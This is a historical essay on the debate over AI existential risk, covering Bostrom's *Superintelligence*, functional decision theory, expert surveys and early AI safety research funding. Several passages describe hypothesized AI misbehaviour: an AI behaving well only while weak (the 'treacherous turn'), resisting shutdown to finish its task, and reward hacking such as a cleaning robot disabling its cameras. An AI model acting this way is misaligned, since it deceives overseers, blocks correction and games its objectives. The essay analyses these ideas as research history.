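Nielsen argued that nobody understood the brain or AI well enough to put any of these probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and he raised the minimum for the last step to 20%. Their product then lies between 0.2% and 73%. A commenter noticed that this range depends on how finely one divides the argument. Splitting a step in two and giving each half 20% to 90% changes the range for that step to 4% to 81%. Nielsen's method therefore can't establish a minimum probability, but it shows that a confident dismissal needs a reason.

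### The institute in an academic book

Chalmers had mostly argued that superintelligence was possible. *The Singularity Overview and Framework*, a 2012 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, criticised him for not explaining clearly why this might threaten humanity's existence. The institute's staff tried to explain this to academics in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), an academic volume published by Springer. The editors said they had invited contributors because many people doubted the scientific rigour of such forecasts. On the book's website, they described the essays and commentaries as peer-reviewed and promised to treat the singularity as a "falsifiable conjecture".

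Critics' replies appeared directly after most chapters. The table of contents from co-editor Steinhart lists Robin Hanson responding to Muehlhauser and Salamon, and the philosopher Colin Allen responding to Yudkowsky. In a later section on scepticism, Yudkowsky answered two authors who expected progress to slow down. The book also included Loosemore, who had lost access to Yudkowsky's mailing list in 2006. He and Goertzel argued that an intelligence explosion was probable.

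*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) is an academically edited version of the institute's argument. Muehlhauser and Helm define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, so that nobody will assume an intelligent machine must be honest or modest. They then imagine a "Golem Genie", immensely powerful and completely literal, that will enforce whatever moral theory it receives. Told to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience. Told to minimize human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. Told to satisfy people's desires, it may rewire their brains so that they only want to lie on the ground.

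This was a better case than the smiley faces of 2006. It covered several theories that philosophers defend and cited research on how the brain produces pleasure and desire. It also set aside machines that only maximize a reward signal, and cited Hibbard's later work on a different kind of goal. But the genie is dangerous because it is literal, and Hibbard and Yudkowsky had disagreed about whether a real AI would be. The chapter's many references gave much more support to the claim that human values are complicated than to the assumption that a machine would have to receive those values as a precise rule.

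### Oxford and Cambridge

AI risk became a research subject at two universities, one of them Oxford, where Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. The institute held workshops and published technical reports on questions such as how to simulate a brain. In 2008 Oxford University Press published the book Bostrom had been co-editing. It included Yudkowsky's chapter, so Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, reached academic readers through an editor with a university post.

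Huw Price, a professor of philosophy at Cambridge, was more open about wanting respectability. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees, an astronomer and former president of the Royal Society. Price told the Associated Press that people tended to regard the worry about AI as flaky, and that the founders wanted to bring it into the respectable scientific community. Rees's reputation could persuade people to listen to the centre, but neither he nor Price was an expert on AI.

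In January 2013 Price argued in the *New York Times* that biology had already shown how to make intelligence, in the human brain. He allowed that evolution might have reached a limit, or that the problem might be too hard for people to solve, but he asked whether readers would bet their grandchildren on it. Within days Eyal Dechter, a student working on machine learning, replied on a research group's blog with *Is AI scary?* (Dechter, 2013). He wrote that he was not "remotely worried". He had spent many months working on an AI algorithm, and he felt this made his pessimism about such systems "informed".

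Dechter, unlike Price, had daily experience of how hard it was to make these programs work. That experience was useful evidence about the next few years, but much weaker evidence about the lifetimes of Price's grandchildren. Price's question also had a weakness, because one could ask it about any imaginable disaster. It persuades only readers who already think the disaster is likely enough to matter.

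### What "Superintelligence" added

In 2014 Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It put in one place, with references, the case for AI risk that readers had previously had to gather from hundreds of essays and comment threads. Bostrom compared the alternatives at each step. He considered simulated brains and biological enhancement as well as programmed AI. He distinguished methods that limit what a machine can do, such as isolating it from the world, from methods that shape its goals, and looked for faults in each. On tool AI, he argued that a sufficiently powerful search for solutions could produce plans its users never intended. He gave the name "treacherous turn" to the danger Yudkowsky had raised against Hibbard in 2003, that an AI might behave well only while it is weak. In the preface he warned that many of his points were probably wrong.

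He also offered a simple model of how fast a machine might improve:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. If the machine does the work itself, and effort therefore grows in proportion to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance makes intelligence grow exponentially. Growth is even faster if recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine improves by the same amount each year. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

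Bostrom's model turned Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 disagreement into a question about recalcitrance, which he could not measure. Thorstad thought Bostrom had read too much into plausible stories about why recalcitrance would be low. For example, an AI might improve quickly by reading the Library of Congress, but only until it runs out of unread material. Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns from improving simulated brains.

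### Newcomb's problem

A professional philosopher wrote *Superintelligence*. In decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, self-taught writers claimed to have improved on the professionals. Scientific American put "decision theorist" in quotation marks when it introduced Yudkowsky.

The dispute centred on a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

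| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the average winnings are

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Evidential decision theorists choose by this calculation, which treats the player's choice as evidence about what is in the box. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

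Causal decision theorists count only what the choice can cause. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the player does now can change what is in the boxes. If q is the probability that the million is already there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 on average and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is. When one-boxers asked why causal theorists weren't rich, the philosopher David Lewis answered that the predictor had reserved the riches for people who choose irrationally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and Chalmers, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

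Yudkowsky thought the causal theorist's answer was an excuse, since in his view a rational agent should end up with the money. He and Wei Dai worked out related alternatives around 2010. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, presented a later version called functional decision theory. The subject mattered to MIRI because other agents might read or copy an AI's program to predict what it will do. This kind of research later became a shrinking share of work on AI safety.

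Their theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Two working calculators give the same answer to 7 × 8, although neither affects the other, because both compute the same thing. Likewise, a very accurate predictor must be computing something close to the player's own decision. The player therefore asks which output would have the best results wherever anyone computes the function. If the output is "one box", the predictor's model also gave "one box", so the box contains the million.

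Functional decision theory does not treat every correlation as a reason to act. In an example that MIRI's researchers used, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor then writes to say that it sends this letter only if there are no termites and the homeowner will pay $1,000, or if there are termites and the homeowner will refuse. Paying would be strong evidence that the house is sound, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But the payment does nothing about termites. People who pay such letters have infested houses as often as people who refuse, and also lose $1,000 whenever the house is sound. An agent who follows functional decision theory therefore refuses.

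### The referees' objections

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round, and the editors rejected it. In December 2018 he published his objections, which is unusual for a referee, partly to explain to Yudkowsky and Soares's many readers outside universities why academics had not adopted their theory.

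Schwarz thought the paper often compared agents who faced different situations. People known to refuse blackmail receive fewer threats, so they benefit from being disposed to refuse. It doesn't follow that refusing is rational for somebody who has already received a threat and would lose more by refusing. He also imagined a man who is certain that having children would make him miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. Since he prefers a miserable life to none, the theory recommends that he have children, although his choice can't affect whether he was born.

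William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had published on decision theory, posted a critique of functional decision theory on Less Wrong in 2019. In his main example, a player must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the player to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box only if a simulation of the player chose the right. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and it left a note saying it had predicted "right". Under functional decision theory, the player should take the left box, because an agent who always does so almost never finds a bomb there and saves $100. MacAskill thought this was absurd when the player can see the bomb. He proposed that people who know exactly what each option will give them should take the best one.

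The theory's defenders answer that almost nobody who would take the left box will ever be in this position. That is true, but it supports adopting the policy before the predictor acts, and the player has to choose afterwards. Defenders think a rational agent still keeps to the policy then, and most causal theorists disagree. A more accurate predictor wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

MacAskill's other main objection is harder to dismiss. A predictor who simulates the player is computing the player's decision function, but one who relies on a correlation between nationality and one-boxing is not. Many methods lie between these two, and Yudkowsky and Soares had given no rule for when a rough model counts as the same function. So the player's best choice could change sharply at a boundary that nobody knew how to draw.

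Soares had also written a paper with Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher who worked for a time at Bostrom's institute. MIRI released "Cheating Death in Damascus" in 2017, before Schwarz and MacAskill posted their critiques, and the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most selective in the field, published it in 2020. The title comes from a case that causal theorists already found awkward. Death, who predicts very accurately, is waiting in whichever city he expects a man to be in tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or pay to travel to Aleppo. If he is inclined to stay, he should expect Death in Damascus, so Aleppo looks better, but once he is inclined to leave, Damascus looks better. Levinstein and Soares argued that he should stay, because Death's prediction will match his choice either way and staying saves him the fare.

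Writing for philosophers affected how the theory's supporters argued for it, though peer review did not change its answer to Newcomb's problem. Levinstein and Soares compared the theory with its rivals on examples that philosophers took seriously. They also acknowledged that a complete version would need to explain what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output, and when two programs are similar enough to count as the same.

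The open commentary on Chalmers's article had a clearer effect. Bostrom and the Singularity Institute's Carl Shulman pointed out that every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens, so its appearance on Earth may be weak evidence of how hard it is to produce. Chalmers decided to give the argument from evolution only a secondary role and relied mainly on brain simulation.

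## 2014 to 2017: whether real AI researchers were worried

In 2014 scientists and business leaders far better known than philosophers such as Bostrom began to warn about AI. That May the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in a newspaper that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. In October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, compared AI research to summoning a demon. In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said he didn't understand why some people were not concerned. The same month nearly 200 public intellectuals answered a question from the website Edge about machines that think. According to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, the editors mentioned Bostrom and Hawking when they posed the question.

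In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, posted on Slate Star Codex in May 2015, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a change in how people dismissed AI risk. He remembered the usual response in about 2007 as "come back when anyone believes this besides random Internet crackpots". Once Hawking, Musk and Gates believed in the risk, he wrote, people answered that real experts in the field did not.

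This was a better objection than the old one. Hawking's eminence in physics was poor evidence that he was right about software, just as Linus Pauling's Nobel Prize was poor evidence for his claims about vitamin C. Still, the objection was inaccurate from the start. The newspaper put Hawking's name in the headline, but one of his three co-authors was Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

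### "None of them are AI researchers"

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years. He thought people had seen real advances in one part of AI and wrongly concluded that a machine with a will of its own was close. In a July 2017 interview he named Hawking and Martin Rees and said that what such people had in common was that "they don't work in AI themselves". He added that people who did work in AI knew how hard it was to get anything to work in a product.

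In early 2015, two leaders of deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks, played down worries about superintelligence. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, said of people who asked what would stop a superintelligent machine from removing its own safeguards, "Most of these people are not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists." He considered the question so distant that it belonged in science fiction. He also had the AI winters in mind, and had written in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars and said that few of the people he talked to thought AI was on a path to "sentience and consciousness".

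In May 2015, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam collected several AI researchers' opinions in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, published on Marginal Revolution. He wrote of Musk, Hawking and Gates that "None of them are AI researchers", and admitted that he wasn't one either, though he had managed some. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", and that an intelligent computer need not form its own goals. Michael Littman of Brown University was more concerned about trading programs crashing the economy. Naam himself argued that companies have little reason to build a self-driving car that has opinions and might ask for a raise, because nobody wants to buy one.

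LeCun and Brooks spoke from relevant experience when they said human-level AI was far off. Ng and Naam were answering a different argument from Bostrom's. His paperclip maximizer has no feelings or opinions and causes a disaster by pursuing the goal its programmers gave it. The example also answers part of Etzioni's objection, since Bostrom agreed that a machine need not invent its own goals.

MacDonald's *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?* quotes one AI researcher's stronger version of this argument alongside a complaint about "people with no real knowledge of AI". The researcher argued that evolution gave humans an instinct for self-preservation and gave some of them a desire to dominate others, but that machines will not have these instincts unless someone builds them in, which designers would try to avoid. The usual reply is the instrumental convergence thesis,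 which holds that a machine may resist being switched off simply because it can't finish its task once it is off.

### Russell's answer

Russell had made that reply in November 2014, when Edge published a discussion called "The Myth of AI". He set consciousness aside and asked what happens when a machine is very good at making decisions but people have described its objective badly. If the objective mentions only some of the world's variables, the machine will often push the others to extreme values when that raises its score even slightly.

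A small example shows the effect. A machine divides 100 units of water between a farm and a river, and its only objective is the harvest:

harvest = 10 × √(water sent to the farm).

With 90 units the harvest is 94.9, and with all 100 it is 100. The machine therefore dries up the river to gain about 5%. It does this because nobody included the river in the objective, not out of hostility to the fish. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas and wrote that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

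The mathematics is simple and correct, and it answers Ng and Naam, and most of what Etzioni had said. But an engineer who saw the river falling would add a term for it and run the program again. Russell's argument is frightening only if the machine can prevent the correction or acts too fast for anyone to make it, so the argument still depends on how capable the machine is and how suddenly it becomes that capable.

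Russell told people who thought that day was centuries away about Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time. In September 1933 Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a good reason to distrust an expert who says "never", but it doesn't show how often such experts are wrong.

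Other supporters answered the critics one at a time. Muehlhauser (2015), in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, indexed these answers by the mistake he thought each critic had made. His most common labels were "timelines" and "malevolence confusion", and he filed a reply to Brooks under both. The labels are mild competence attacks, but each one leads to an argument that a reader can check.

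### Alexander's list

Alexander answered Naam with a list of his own. He accepted only researchers in AI or machine learning who were either full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers or well-respected scientists at large companies. They also had to have made several strong statements that a singularity was near, that superintelligence posed an extreme risk, or both. He found ten living researchers who qualified, including Russell; Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. He added Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

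These names disproved the claim that no leading AI researcher took the subject seriously. They were weaker evidence of worry, because a researcher could be listed just for expecting a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to end human dominance and welcomed it. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision, wrote that superhuman AI might come within 20 or 30 years, but he said little about the dangers beyond that he was not in the "super-optimistic camp". Alexander accused Naam of cherry-picking sceptics, but he had searched for believers himself, with help from people at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. Neither man's examples showed what most AI researchers thought.

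Alexander also claimed that the sceptics and the believers hardly disagreed. He said both camps thought that a few bright people should start on the problem but that nobody should panic or ban research. He quoted LeCun as saying that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for precautions and ethics panels. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom journalists often presented as a sceptic, thought the stakes were high enough to justify some work on even a small chance. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was encouraged. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015), she summed up the common ground as "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

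That was true of the practical advice, but two people can recommend the same small research programme even if one puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand and the other at one in two. Alexander himself pointed out two real differences. The camps disagreed about whether AI might improve too suddenly for people to react, and therefore about when to start work. Etzioni also rejected, or perhaps misunderstood, a premise of the argument.

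In the comments, a reader compared AI researchers to astrophysicists who expect to find life on Mars. The reader argued that people who are optimistic about a subject are more likely to take it up, so it is no surprise that some AI researchers believe in superintelligence. Alexander replied that critics couldn't dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust. Another reader answered that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but someone who believes it has no grounds for citing LeCun and Ng as authorities either.

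### Panels and polls before 2014

Polling many AI researchers was a better way to find out what they thought. In 1972, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, had asked 67 computer scientists working in or near the field about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

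In 2009 Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. They reported general scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but agreed that more research on the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. This was as close as the field came to an official view. However, Horvitz chose the members and they deliberated together, so the panel was not a survey of independent opinions. Nor was it unanimous, as David McAllester, who led the discussion of long-term control and later appeared on Alexander's list, called the prospect of self-improving machines "incredibly dangerous".

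Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported the survey that most people cited in 2014 and 2015. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to four groups and asked when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They avoided the terms "artificial intelligence" and "singularity" in the question because either might put some people off. They also asked how likely superintelligence was within 30 years of such a machine, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. The dates and superintelligence figures below are medians, and the catastrophe figures are means.

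| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of that | Chance of existential catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
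| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

The last row is misleading, because 42% of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, and they expected the earliest dates and the most danger. The most-cited authors are a better test of mainstream opinion. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014), a response to the coverage of Musk and Hawking, began with this group's answers. The group gave an 8% chance of existential catastrophe and a further 13% chance of an outcome that was bad on balance. Those estimates are high, but they come from a sample of 29 people.

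The other 71 may have thought the questions were foolish. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticized AI since the 1960s, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 people who had not replied, pressing them to answer, but only three did. Three answers are too few to show whether the rest agreed with Dreyfus.

### Etzioni's poll

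Etzioni thought that Bostrom had surveyed the wrong people. In March 2016 AAAI sent a question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 who replied:

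| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share |
| --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

In September Etzioni published these figures in MIT Technology Review under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5% of the Fellows placed superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also printed some of their comments. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reports that one anonymous Fellow called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" whose institute existed to find threats, and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI. The remark about the institute was a motive attack and had no bearing on when anyone would build a superintelligence.

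The poll did not contradict the earlier survey. Twenty-five years from March 2016 was 2041. A machine can't greatly surpass human ability before it has reached it, so for any respondent

P(superintelligence by 2041) ≤ P(human-level AI by 2041).

The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. A straight line between those points gives about 36% by 2041. Even if superintelligence followed human-level AI immediately, someone with these views would think it more likely to arrive after 2041 than before. Etzioni did not ask for probabilities, so that person would tick "more than 25 years".

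Etzioni's poll also did not ask about danger, as Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered the poll and chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom had written that the experts in his surveys put too little probability on late dates. By Etzioni's reasoning, neither Russell nor Bostrom considered superintelligent AI a threat. Dafoe and Russell wrote that by the same logic people should ignore climate change, and that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They added that more than half of the most-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher.

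Etzioni had also complained that pessimists forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that a nuclear engineer who studies meltdowns has not forgotten about cheap electricity. They thought the dispute over surveys distracted readers from the book's central argument, which did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon.

They were right about what Etzioni's poll could show, but too harsh in calling it inferior. Its question on timing drew 80 replies from eminent researchers, compared with 29 from the most-cited group in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and it had a better response rate. A quarter of the Fellows thought that superintelligence would never come, which was awkward for Bostrom's side. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4% had said that the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50%, though human-level AI is an easier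 standard to meet.

Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologized for printing the comparison with Trump and said he had also apologized to Bostrom by email. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but maintained that scientists should assess the risk from data and that his poll was such data. His reply did not address the point about timing and worry, but he conceded most of it in an interview with Inverse, where he said that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. He denied that it was urgent, and pointed out that current programs routinely failed an eighth-grade science test.

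### The 2016 survey of conference authors

Earlier that year Katja Grace, who ran a small research project called AI Impacts, had begun a larger survey with several colleagues. They wrote to everyone who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, rather than surveying people at conferences on AGI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that 352 of the 1,634 researchers replied, or 21%.

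The researchers gave inconsistent dates. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by about 2061, but when asked the same about every occupation, they gave 2136. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. According to AI Impacts, researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. The answers vary too much for any of these dates to represent the opinion of the field.

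Grace and her colleagues showed respondents a version of Russell's argument and asked whether the problem it described was important. In a 2017 Slate Star Codex post, Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, reported that 70% considered the problem at least moderately important. Only 5% placed it among the most important in the field, and 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

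Alexander found this combination strange, and tried to estimate how many of the experts should have been alarmed. Half of them gave at least a 10% chance to human-level AI within ten years, about 40% thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70% accepted Russell's point. If the three opinions are independent, the share who hold all of them is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 14%.

He compared this with the 5% who put the problem among the most important. But he acknowledged that the opinions may not be independent. Without assuming independence, the share could be anything from 0% to 40%, so the comparison can't show that the experts were inconsistent.

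Grace also asked the researchers what misunderstandings they saw among people worried about AI. Grace (2017) sorted 74 written answers, many of which said that AI worked well only on narrow, well-specified problems, often failed on slight variations of them, and was unimaginably far from general ability. Grace accepted that AI researchers knew more about this than she did, and concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. She was less inclined to defer to them on unemployment or other social effects, since the relevant social scientists did not seem to have settled those questions. She also suspected that the AI researchers had misread the disagreement, because many took it for granted that nobody should worry about something decades away and so assumed that anyone who was worried must expect it soon.

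### Later surveys

Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 round covered six publication venues and drew 2,778 replies. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared the three rounds:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
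| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

By 2023, 54% of surveyed AI researchers called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39% in 2016. Most also gave at least a 5% chance to something like human extinction. However, 55% thought that people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research, which matched Brooks and LeCun's view that outsiders were confused.

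Other surveys found less concern. Grace and colleagues describe a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues in which 524 machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang's team had reworded or altered many of the questions. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

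Critics said worried researchers were more likely to reply to surveys. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that only 15% had responded in 2023, and suggested that people who thought the risk was silly might never have opened the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answered that the invitation did not mention risk, that most respondents were paid, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

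In 2023, 38% of the 2,704 people who answered the question, or about 1,030 researchers, gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Grace's group had written to about 20,000 people, so even if everyone who didn't reply was unconcerned, the share would still be about 5% of those contacted. A thousand researchers who had published in leading venues are enough to refute the claim that nobody in AI is worried, but not to show that most of the field is.

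In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics also questioned the motives behind the survey, objecting to its links with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. Grace replied that she could hardly disprove the association, but had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against AI causing extinction.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The newest survey, from another source, asked about policy, and more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% had preferred slower progress and 39% faster. The samples and questions differ, so the results may not show a real change in opinion.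 By the time of the newest survey, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent people in the field, had issued their own warnings.

### What a count can settle

Naam and Etzioni had treated AI researchers' opinions as a reason for the public not to worry. The surveys showed that those opinions were not reassuring, but whether they justify alarm depends on how the researchers arrived at their 5% estimate.

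Grace found that people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also put the median chance of extinction or something similar at 5%. This shows, as she argued, that committed worriers had not produced the result, but it also means that many respondents were giving a first impression. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said the subject had been a particular interest. Someone who builds image classifiers and has barely considered the question has little more to go on than an educated outsider. A 2025 survey of how well AI experts knew basic safety concepts gave further reason for doubt.

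The percentages are also uncertain. In a separate study, one group of respondents gave odds of extinction almost a million times lower when the researchers first mentioned other rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replied that nobody had repeated this result, and that a person who means one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. Experts' predicted dates have known problems too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a tendency for forecasters to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, although the evidence comes from a small set of predictions.

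Several objections that did not depend on counts of worried researchers got less attention. LeCun had worried that frightening stories would bring on another AI winter, and a list of names could not settle whether public warnings did more harm than good. The economist Bryan Caplan thought that AI was no more frightening than the humans behind it, because its creators would design it to serve them. A writer on Econlib replied that some humans are very frightening, and imagined someone like the Unabomber with access to advanced AI. Such misuse remains a danger even if Russell's problem has an easy solution.

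The most important neglected question was whether early work would help. In 2016 most researchers accepted that Russell had identified a real problem, but they did not think it was worth much effort yet. Etzioni later proposed waiting for specific warning signs, such as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that could formulate their own learning problems, according to notes on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *new article from oren etzioni*. Waiting is sensible if there would be enough time after those signs to make a dangerous machine safe before it arrived. The surveys covered when machines would reach various levels of ability, but not how long the safety research would take.

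## 2015 to 2026: how the subject became a professional research field

The polls asked AI researchers whether anybody should work on AI risk. From 2015 onwards, some of those researchers were paid to do it.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought about 80 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a long weekend of talks. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists guests from both sides of several old arguments. Hibbard and Yudkowsky, who had argued more than a decade earlier about machines rewarded for human happiness, both came, as did Hanson, Bostrom, Muehlhauser and the founders of DeepMind. Yudkowsky sat on a panel called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" with DeepMind's Shane Legg. The organizers barred journalists and forbade anyone to repeat what others had said. Nine of the eleven people on the scientific committee worked in AI, including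 Russell, Norvig and the two chairs of the AAAI panel of 2009.

The meeting produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". In *2015*, the institute's review of its year, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone had signed by the end. This was the organizers' account of guests they had chosen, and a person could sign without believing that AI might cause extinction. The names still mattered, and *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, the Cambridge centre that Price had co-founded, lists Yudkowsky and Bostrom alongside Russell, Norvig, Horvitz and the president of AAAI.

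Musk then pledged $10 million, saying he agreed with "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won a total of about $7 million for up to three years' work. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. The grants came to about fourteen times the Singularity Institute's annual spending in 2011, which was about $500,000. One went to a researcher at MIRI, and others went to established figures in the field, including the presidents of AAAI and of the field's main international conference.

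### From smiley faces to a cleaning robot

The new grant holders needed problems they could work on with existing tools. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five such problems. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had questioned MIRI's turn to mathematics at the October 2013 meeting.

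"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discussed accidents, meaning unintended harm caused by poor design. It argued that people could discuss accidents without bringing in superintelligence, and that bringing it in could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Its main example was a robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Older argument it resembles | Proposed experiment |
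| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side effects | Knock over a vase on the quickest route | Russell on variables missing from an objective | Move a block past obstacles that change every time, with no instruction to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | Shut off its cameras so that it sees no mess | Yudkowsky's smileys | Let a program distort its own inputs, and see whether it still does the task |
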